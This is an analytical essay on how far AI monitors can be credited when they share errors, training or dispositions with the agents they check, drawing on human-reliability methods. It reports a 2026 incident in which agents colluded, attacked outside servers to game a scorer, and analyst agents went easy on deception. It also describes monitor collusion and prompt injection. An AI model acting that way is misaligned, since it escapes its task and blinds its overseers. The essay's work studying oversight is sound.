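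*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carries about as much information as two independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of that correlation comes from the events, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

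Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, even after allowing for some wrong options being more tempting than others. For each pair, they estimated how tempting the wrong options were from the answers of the other 36 models. The remaining agreement averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This correction suits the question of what makes two particular models alike, but it removes too much when the question is how much credit a monitor deserves, because a monitor that makes the same error as every other model still misses it.

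The evidence on lineage is less consistent. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same family would have more strongly correlated errors. The correlation within families was 0.19 higher than between families on one dataset, but 0.08 lower on another. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable difference between the errors of related and unrelated small models on estimation problems. In its main dataset, the errors of two single answers had a correlation of 0.59 if the answers came from different models and 0.91 if they came from the same model.

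Answer formats may also produce some of the agreement. When Ali compared 24 models on multiple-choice questions, the strongest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small model, so it cannot account for results on leading models. But a study that does not change the order of the options may mistake a preference for option C for a blind spot in monitoring.

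Together, these results make it hard to justify assuming zero dependence between any two leading models. They do not show that a monitor from another company is nearly independent of the agent, or that a monitor from the same company is always much worse.

### Why agreement is not a miss rate

Placing a monitor on THERP's scale requires the probability that it fails to flag an error, given that a particular agent made the error. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the probability that two models give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong, so it excludes questions the second model got right.

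The two quantities can be connected when a monitor works out its own answer and flags any that differs from the agent's. Such a monitor misses an error only if it arrives at the same wrong answer. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the agent got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, its miss rate is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Kim and colleagues used this kind of check in part of their study, marking one model's answers against another's. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model used as the key.

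CAPA does not determine the miss rate either, because it also counts agreement on right answers, as Tieman and Markou point out. In the example above, both models were right 80% of the time and CAPA was 0.4. That value fits a pair in which the second model fails on 50% of the first one's errors and nearly always gives the same wrong answer, but also a pair in which it fails on 63% of them and gives the same wrong answer half of those times. A monitor that compares answers would miss 45% of the first model's errors in the first case and 32% in the second.

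Most monitors read the agent's work instead of redoing it, which can make errors easier or harder to catch. A model that would have made the same mistake may notice it when it sees the result, as a person can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve one. But a persuasive argument may lead a model to accept a wrong answer even when it would have answered correctly by itself. Agreement on wrong answers is probably most informative for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

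In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) come closer to THERP's quantity by measuring how often a model accepts another model's wrong answer after reading it. They tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. This supports the idea that lineage affects the check itself. But Lu and colleagues average over all the errors in each group without matching them for difficulty, and a family with subtler errors would produce more misses whichever model checked them.

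Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written, then had that model and three others review them. Two reviews by the same model overlapped in 52% of the errors they found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Song excluded one run because he could not confirm that its records were genuine model output, and he could not separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better one. Even with cleaner data, we could learn about *k* and the overlap between reviewers from planted errors, but not how often a reviewer misses the errors that the performer makes unprompted.

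### How to measure dependence for an AI pair

The right measurement compares a monitor's miss rates on two sets of real errors, one from the agent or a model closely related to it and the other from unrelated models. The errors in both sets should be equally hard to spot, and the monitor should use the same alarm threshold for both.

Suppose that a monitor misses 10% of the errors from unrelated models and 40% of those from the agent. By Yang and Park's estimator,

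*a* = (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.33

This lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. The credit factor is 1/0.40, or 2.5. A developer who had tested the monitor only on unrelated errors would have claimed 10. If *a* stayed the same, no improvement in the monitor's general skill could raise the credit factor above 3.

The two sets of errors need to be matched for difficulty because the agent may be more capable than the unrelated models and make subtler errors. The value of *a* would then reflect both lineage and difficulty. One way to match the sets is to have a third model, unrelated to either source, review all the errors, and to select two sets that it misses equally often. The credit factor for this agent would be 2.5 whether the cause was lineage or difficulty, but the cause determines whether replacing the monitor with an unrelated one would help.

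A crossed test can partly separate shared errors from differences in error difficulty and monitor leniency, even without perfect matching. Take two agents from different families and two monitors, one from each family, and have both monitors review both agents' errors. If each monitor misses 40% of the errors made by the agent from its own family and 10% of the other agent's, neither a harder set of errors nor a more lenient monitor can explain the result. *Verification Mirage* (2026) applies a larger version of this design to questions about medical images. Six models reviewed the wrong answers of all six, and the analysis accounted for each reviewer's leniency and each question's difficulty. It found that models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models. The same design would also work for models that share a base, a teacher or a developer.

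The developer should set the alarm threshold beforehand, for instance at the level where the monitor flags 2% of harmless actions, and keep it there. If the monitor gives lower suspicion scores to all of a related model's work, good and bad alike, a lower threshold for that model would catch some of the errors the monitor missed. If it gives low scores only to the errors the two models share, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

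Unrelated models are an imperfect source for *k* because they have probably read much of the same text as the monitor. They will share some of the monitor's errors, which makes *k* too high and *a* too low. Human errors would avoid part of this problem but may differ in kind from an AI agent's. If the monitor missed only 5% of comparable human errors, *a* would rise from 0.33 to 0.37. The credit factor would not change, because it depends only on the 40%.

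A developer needs more errors to detect a smaller difference in miss rates. The usual sample-size formula gives about 32 errors from each source for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 40%. Distinguishing zero from low dependence, where the miss rates are 10% and 14.5%, would take about 830 from each. A capable agent may not make that many serious errors in a year, so a developer would find it hard to collect enough evidence to claim near-independence.

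## When the same model performs and checks

A monitor is most closely related to the agent it checks when both are the same model. Many coding tools use one model to write a change to a program and then review it. The review may take place in the same conversation, where the work appears as the model's own earlier message, or in a fresh one, where the model receives only the finished work and whatever else the developer adds. The developer may instead give the review to a sibling, a different model from the same family, often a larger or smaller one.

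Swain and Guttmann gave people little or no credit for checking their own work, but there are reasons to expect more of a model checking its own. The checker is as skilled as the performer, and skill at a task helps in judging it. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models compare pairs of answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems also picked the right answer more often, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A reviewer in the same conversation also has every instruction and file that the agent had, which helps when whether an action is harmful depends on what the user asked for.

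Same-conversation review is also cheap, because the software can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*). A fresh conversation loses that saving but may still cost less than a second company's model. In tests reported in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a solution to a programming problem for 19 cents on average. Adding a review brought the total to 31 cents with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and 44 cents with Claude Opus 4.7.

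### The same action in two positions

A chat model receives a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or its own. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when its position in the conversation marks it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same action in three positions. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in a user's turn in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it appeared as the model's own last turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

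In one task, the model wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness from 0 to 10. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. In a second task, the researchers hid instructions to write something insecure in code comments that looked like a maintainer's notes. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the model reads while it works. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the instruction, so every approval was a miss. The computer-use tasks included 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulation in which an email assistant could leak confidential documents.

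Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The ratings of bad patches rose more than those of good ones, so moving the alarm threshold would not fully restore the monitor's performance.

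In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), the average risk rating across 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link, fell from 82 out of 100 in the baseline condition to 61 in the previous-turn condition. With an alarm threshold of 70, an action with the average rating would have set off the alarm in a fresh conversation but not in the original one. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline condition but 0 after leaking it. Such reversals were five to ten times more common than reversals in the opposite direction.

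### From approvals to a degree of dependence

In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. The credit factor therefore falls to a fifth of its baseline value. Khullar and colleagues state this ratio but show the approval rates themselves only in a chart, so the value of *a* is best given as a range. If the baseline miss rate is k, the miss rate in the original conversation is 5k, and Yang and Park's estimator gives

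*a* = (5k − k)/(1 − k) = 4k/(1 − k)

| Baseline miss rate | Miss rate in the original conversation | *a* | Credit, baseline | Credit, original conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

The same fivefold increase could mean slightly less than low dependence or much more than high dependence, depending on the baseline rate. That rate cannot exceed 0.2, because at 0.2 a fivefold increase means the monitor approves every insecure patch in the original conversation.

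These values cover only the dependence that the conversation adds. The baseline monitor is still the same model as the agent, so its miss rate may already be higher than its miss rate on unrelated errors. The two sources combine by multiplication. If shared weights remove a fraction *w* of the monitor's catches, and the shared conversation removes a fraction *c* of the rest, then

1 − *a* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*)

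Suppose a monitor misses 5% of unrelated errors, 10% of its own errors in a fresh conversation and 50% of them in the original one. Then *w* is 0.05, *c* is 0.44 and *a* is 0.47. The credit factor falls from 20 to 10 because of the shared weights and from 10 to 2 because of the conversation. A developer could recover the second loss, but not the first, by moving the review to a fresh conversation.

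### Why tests on fixed examples look too good

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions that people or other models produced. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias was usually weak or absent on such examples, even when they placed the examples in the monitor's own turn. The bias was largest when a model rated its own code patches. In both self-attributed conditions, the AUROC was 0.99 for another model's patches, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for the monitor's own. The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating in this comparison, but its charts for other pairs of models show the same pattern.

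A developer who used the fixed set would therefore choose an alarm threshold as if the monitor separated good from bad almost perfectly, but the monitor would perform worse in deployment. This repeats the mistake in the earlier safety case. A larger test set would not correct it, because the examples would still come from the wrong source. The test has to use actions that the agent produced itself, in the position they will occupy in deployment. However, fixed examples do not always hide the bias. Ratings still shifted in the prepared computer-use scenarios, which were all fixed.

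The action is identical in each comparison, so differences in quality or style cannot explain the difference in ratings. A harsher baseline prompt cannot explain it either, because that would also have lowered the ratings of other models' work, which barely changed. Telling the monitor who wrote the patch had little effect. When the researchers told a monitor in a fresh conversation either that it had written the patch or that another model had, its average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale, so removing the author's name from a review would do little good.

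Khullar and colleagues also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They did not establish what causes the bias. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in an agent's work over many hours is unknown.

### Correcting other people's errors but not its own

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) studied a related failure, which he calls the self-correction blind spot. He inserted the same wrong answer into either a user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Some errors were trivial, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, while others were mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. The model corrected many of the errors in the user's message, so lack of knowledge could not explain why it failed to correct the same errors in its own reply.

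Tsui measures the blind spot as

1 − (correction rate for its own errors)/(correction rate for the user's errors)

This equals *a* if k is the miss rate for errors in the user's message. The average over 14 open models was 0.645, between THERP's high and complete levels. Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, averaged 0.414. On the trivial questions, it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% when the error was its own. If we treat this as a check, the credit factor falls from about 330 to 1.7.

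These figures probably overstate the dependence of a monitor, because nobody asked the models to check anything. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Much of the blind spot therefore came from models not starting to check. Tsui attributes this to training data, because common sets of example answers contain almost no cases of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

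This may explain why Tsui reached a different conclusion about reasoning from Khullar and colleagues. Tsui found little or no blind spot in models trained to reason at length, which often stop to reconsider without being told to. Khullar and colleagues asked every monitor for a rating, so each was already checking, and the bias affected the judgement itself.

### Preferring its own answers

Studies of self-preference measure which of two answers a judge picks when one is its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) describes the bias as a model rating its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. The three models it tested could tell their own text from others' more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at telling them apart, self-preference rose or fell along with that ability.

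But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions with known answers and looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Both findings can be true because the model was seldom wrong. The second matters more for a monitor, because a check is useful only when there is an error to catch.

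Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation, that a model which answers a question wrongly may be too unsure of the subject to judge anyone's answer to it. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, that rate accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, the remaining self-preference was about zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 models but rose to 12 percentage points for the 32-billion-parameter version.

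Roytburg and colleagues' correction measures how much a model favors its own answers, but it does not justify restoring credit to a same-model check, because the checker still misses errors on hard questions, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Hiding who wrote the answer would not help with those errors, but an unrelated monitor would if different questions were hard for it.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed here too. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after applying their correction.

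### What a fresh conversation removes

Khullar and colleagues remedy self-attribution bias by copying the action and the record of what led to it into a new conversation. In *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, an online discussion of the paper, they add that monitors in the baseline condition rated their own patches hardly more leniently than other models' patches. This is encouraging, but the comparison uses average ratings over all patches. A monitor could give its own patches a normal average rating and still miss more errors in them than in other models' patches.

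A fresh conversation may not help a model find errors it did not make. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted errors in Claude Opus 4.6's work and had the same model review it. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh conversation and 28% in the original one. A second review in the original conversation found 23%, with more false alarms. Song first reported that a review in a fresh conversation was clearly better than a single review in the original one, but withdrew that claim after excluding one run. Because the model had not made these errors itself, the result fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that the bias is weak on other people's work.

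Song's experiment does not support the argument that a reviewer benefits from the full context. Reviewers in a fresh conversation who also received the original instructions found 22% of the errors, fewer than those who saw only the finished work, although the difference in overall performance was not statistically significant. Context may matter more for harmful actions, where the reviewer has to know what the user authorised.

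### What a fresh conversation leaves

The errors that remain after a model checks its own work are mainly the ones it would make again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and then sampled 15 more with some randomness. Errors that varied between attempts were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

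A new conversation gives the model another attempt, which helps only if the model can answer differently. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that treats disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of error. For science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.88 on errors that varied between attempts and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, which the model repeated (guessing would give 0.5). Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.63, respectively. Self-consistent errors resemble the misread instruction in the tax return, which waiting a day does not correct.

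For a monitor that works out the answer again in a fresh conversation, *a* is roughly the fraction of the agent's errors that are self-consistent. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent. Then *a* is 0.2 and the credit factor cannot exceed 5. If a better version makes the same 20 self-consistent errors but only 20 others, *a* rises to 0.5 and the limit falls to 2. Progress would then reduce the value of the agent's review of itself, even though the agent would be safer. This inference comes from short factual questions and older models, and a monitor that reads the work instead of redoing it may catch some self-consistent errors.

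Tsui measured this more directly by taking errors that small models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual questions, and showing them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. If every other case counts as a miss, the credit factor is at most about 1.1. That estimate is too harsh, since a monitor can recognise an error without being able to correct it, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

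Xiang and colleagues' results for newer models are better. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 116 programming problems, then had each model review both models' drafts in a separate call, without running the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Credit on failed drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 4.7 |
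| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 1.4 |

The credit here again counts a failed repair as a miss. GPT-5.5's review of its own code was useful, though less so than a review by the stronger model. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired as many of its own failures as GPT-5.5 did and broke far fewer working programs, so replacing its self-review with a review by an unrelated but weaker model would have made the final code worse. With only ten failures, the true repair rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The experiment also has no set of unrelated errors of equal difficulty, so it gives the value of each check but not *a*.

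### A sibling as the monitor

Using a sibling model from the same family as the checker avoids part of the problem. Khullar and colleagues found the largest bias when a model rated its own patches, in a comparison that included siblings such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. But a sibling may still favor the same kinds of text as the agent. They cite research that traces self-preference to familiarity, with models scoring text higher when it is more predictable to them. They also cite research in which models favored text from their own family as well as their own text.

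Lu and colleagues had models check, in fresh conversations, their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from models in other families. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the monitor had accepted it. On average, this gain was smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two families trained to reason at length, the gain from self-checking was minimal. One likely reason is that these models already check their work as they solve a problem, so the errors that reach the monitor are ones the same model has already missed once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

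A large model from the same family as the performer can still be a better monitor than a small model from another family. Tan and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal states of different models as those models processed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions. On self-consistent errors, detectors based on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, both had an AUROC of 0.81. Detectors based on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size both reached 0.87.

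## Trusted and untrusted monitors, and failures that are not errors

Every monitor considered so far would report an error if it detected one. That includes monitors with self-attribution bias, whose leniency is unintentional. But a monitor might also recognise a harmful action and deliberately not report it. Swain and Guttmann exclude such malevolent behaviour in their first chapter, describing it as deliberate and "calculated to produce a harmful effect".

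Reason's *The Human Contribution* describes violations of safety rules as usually deliberate but without malice. People mean to break the rule but not to cause the accident that occasionally follows. Reason says the operators at Chernobyl faced a double bind. The friend who stood in as inspector at the assembly plant also committed a violation, because he knew he had not looked up the torque himself. Swain and Guttmann allow for some of this. They warn analysts not to assume people will always do what they are told, and their rate for misused checklists includes deliberate shortcuts.

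A monitor might let a harmful action pass because it learned in training to put finishing the task above the rules, which would be a violation in Reason's sense, or because it favors the harmful result. In both cases, making the monitor better at recognizing harm would not help.

### Adding deliberate silence to the formula

A disposition here is a lasting tendency that a model acquires in training, whether or not the model has anything like human intentions. Suppose that an agent deliberately takes a harmful action. Let c now stand for the probability that the monitor shares the agent's disposition and so stays silent, and let m be its ordinary miss rate, which is the probability that it misses the action when it is trying to catch it. A monitor that shares the disposition misses the action for certain, and one that does not share it misses with probability m. Therefore

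conditional miss rate = c + (1 − c)m

This is THERP's formula with c in place of a and m in place of k. If c is 0.1 and m is 0.05, the conditional miss rate is 0.145, and the credit factor is 6.9 instead of 20. As in THERP, there is a ceiling: no improvement in m can raise the credit factor above 1/c, which is 10 here.

The ordinary miss rate already includes any blind spots that the monitor shares with the agent by accident. If those blind spots correspond to moderate dependence (a = 1/7) and k is 0.05, the monitor catches

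(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 1/7) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.73

of the harmful actions, and the credit factor drops to 3.7.

c must be the probability that the monitor shares the disposition given that the agent has it. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that its training produces a model willing to cause serious harm. If the agent and the monitor came from training processes with nothing in common, c would be at most 0.02. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, a willing agent almost certainly means a willing monitor, and c could be close to 1. It might still be lower, because a model may behave differently when instructed to look for harm. The probability of both a willing agent and a silent monitor is up to 4 in 10,000 in the first case and up to 200 in 10,000 in the second. Using 2% for the copy would repeat the mistake in the earlier safety case.

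This calculation applies only to deliberate harm. A monitor that shares the agent's aims has no reason to hide the agent's unintentional mistakes, so a long record of catching those mistakes is weak evidence that c is low.

### One fact instead of a rate

The analogy with THERP fails when the agent acts more than once. THERP's *a* is a frequency. At high dependence, the checker is bound to miss about half of the performer's errors, and each new error may fall in either half. But c describes uncertainty about whether this particular monitor has the disposition, and that fact is the same for every action it reviews.

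With c at 0.1 and m at 0.05, the probability that two harmful actions both pass is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.102

Squaring 0.145 as if it were a rate would give 0.021, about a fifth of the correct figure. For 100 harmful actions, the correct probability that all of them pass is still about 0.1, but treating 0.145 as a rate would give effectively zero.

Either way, the monitor misses an average of 14.5 out of 100 harmful actions. If 0.145 were a rate, the actual number would nearly always be between 7 and 22. With a fixed disposition, there is a 90% chance that about five actions pass and a 10% chance that all 100 do. The credit factor of 6.9 is therefore an average over two possibilities. The monitor's actual credit factor is either 20 or 1, and the developer does not know which.

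Littlewood and Rushby's C, the probability of a fault shared by both protection channels, is the same kind of number.

People can have fixed dispositions too, and an inspector who covers for a friend may do so every time. But a plant employs many checkers, and one dishonest inspector affects only the work he inspects. A developer may run thousands of copies of one monitor. If one copy has such a disposition, they all do, so adding copies gives no protection against it.

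### Comparing the two kinds of monitor

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a review of safety in systems of AI agents, describes the usual trade-off between trusted and untrusted monitors. Trusted monitors are only partly effective against subtle sabotage. Where a trusted monitor cannot understand a more capable agent's reasoning, developers can use isolated copies of the agent's own model instead. The review's claim that hiding details of the problem from the copy prevents collusion seems too strong. Hiding them may stop the agent from passing a signal to the copy, but two copies with the same disposition would not need one. The monitor could stay silent because it recognises an action that it would have taken itself.

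To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the trusted monitor has a c of 0.01 and an ordinary miss rate of 0.3, and the untrusted monitor has a c of 0.1 and an ordinary miss rate of 0.05. The table assumes that a monitor's ordinary misses are independent from one action to the next.

| Harmful actions | All pass, trusted | All pass, untrusted | At least one passes, trusted | At least one passes, untrusted |
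|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.145 | 0.307 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.515 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.972 | 0.461 |

For a single action, the untrusted monitor is better unless its c is above about 0.27. It is also much better when each action does its own damage, as when an agent leaks one document at a time. The trusted monitor is better against a plan that needs many steps and fails if the monitor flags any of them. Over ten steps, even a weak honest monitor will probably catch at least one, so almost all the remaining risk comes from c.

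The assumption of independence favors the trusted monitor. If the 30% it misses are all actions of a kind it cannot understand, an agent that takes only actions of that kind will get all of them past it. The monitor's weakness is then also fixed from step to step, and its advantage over many steps largely disappears. Agents might also evade monitors on purpose, a possibility researchers study, so a miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to m for deliberate harm.

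### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether models from one developer act together. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack, on tens of thousands of agents. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but they did not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI control. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

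About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face's servers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and most of the attackers hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had publicly released.

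The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Knowingly carrying on like this is close to a violation in Reason's sense. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. Of the 533 agents on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

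This is good evidence that instances of the same model, and of two models from the same developer, can pursue a shared aim without anyone telling them to. But the 90% figure describes only agents that had already spent hours on an unauthorised message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never took part, and many of those may never have found the board.

It says much less about monitors. These agents were all performers, and nobody had asked them to watch each other. They had similar tasks and an interest in the same result, and they could talk to each other. Some thought of alerting a human but decided that it was not their job or saw no way to do it. Neither reason would apply to a monitor, which has been given that job and a way to report. One agent did check another. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset first asked the message board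 for consent, and it dropped the idea when another agent refused because it considered the email social engineering.

The investigation itself came closer to a test of an untrusted monitor. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse the transcripts because there was too much material for three people to read. At least 122 of the transcripts came from the same model. The analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

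Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either analyst was lying, but they say they might not have noticed if one had been. They could not rule out deliberate deception, particularly because reading about agents that cooperated might encourage an analyst to do the same. The leniency could belong to m or to c, with the same outcome for a reader of the report. Without a comparison with another company's model, it is also impossible to tell how much of the leniency came from shared training.

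OpenAI's own technical report contains contrary evidence. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave records of the attack to the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also says that its present system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, these monitors were not disposed to stay silent about this kind of attack. But OpenAI made both claims with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them.

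In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters objects that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of records. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of a million harmless runs would produce 10,000 false alarms. People also have to act on an alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, but the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, so a lack of alarms was not the main problem in this case.

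### What could inform the value of c

A monitor's conduct in real cases is the most direct evidence. If it flags a real and deliberate harmful action by the agent, it does not have a disposition to let all such actions pass. If a human auditor finds that it let one pass, c has to go up. Starting from a c of 0.1 and an m of 0.05, Bayes' rule gives a new value of

0.1/0.145 = 0.69

and a second miss raises it to 0.98. A miss by the trusted monitor in the table would raise its c only from 0.01 to 0.03, because a weak monitor is expected to miss often. A miss by a capable monitor is more suspicious, although the developer should first consider whether the action was simply hard to recognise.

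Developers can also read the reasoning that a monitor writes before it gives its verdict. OpenAI says the agents in the incident reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automated scorers. A monitor that deliberately stayed silent might be equally explicit about doing so. Checking the reasoning would work only as long as models do not learn to keep such plans out of it.

Differences in training matter because they affect whether both models could have acquired the disposition from the same source. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways of communicating during training and that training had reinforced this. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of legitimate training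 that rewarded agents for working together. A monitor that went through the same training could have the same habit. One that did not might be safer, but it could still have learned something similar from pretraining text or a shared teacher.

METR has called for investigators to trace misconduct of this kind to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also wants them to ask whether instances colluded and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The answers would help a developer choose a monitor from outside the affected training runs. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

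Alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive tendencies in a model, can also lower c for both models. The agent's results matter because a willing agent makes the monitor's disposition dangerous, and the monitor's results bear directly on c. But a disposition may appear only in unusual circumstances. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's production software and instructions reduced the tendency to break into outside systems more than 100-fold. A monitor tested only on short, solvable tasks might therefore look safe but behave differently when paired with an agent that has been stuck for days.

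### Is deliberate silence a realistic concern?

The case for setting c to zero is that deliberate silence by a monitor remains speculative. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents aimed to fool an automated scorer and rarely considered hiding from people. OpenAI researchers told them that searches for severe deception in the transcripts had so far found nothing notable. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. On this view, replacing a capable monitor with a weaker one would definitely worsen detection, for a benefit that is only hypothetical. With the values in the table and c at zero for both monitors, the trusted monitor would miss 30 harmful actions in 100 and the untrusted one would miss 5.

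Others see the incident as a sign of a deeper problem. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, rejects the view it attributes to OpenAI, that the problem is mostly prosaic. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

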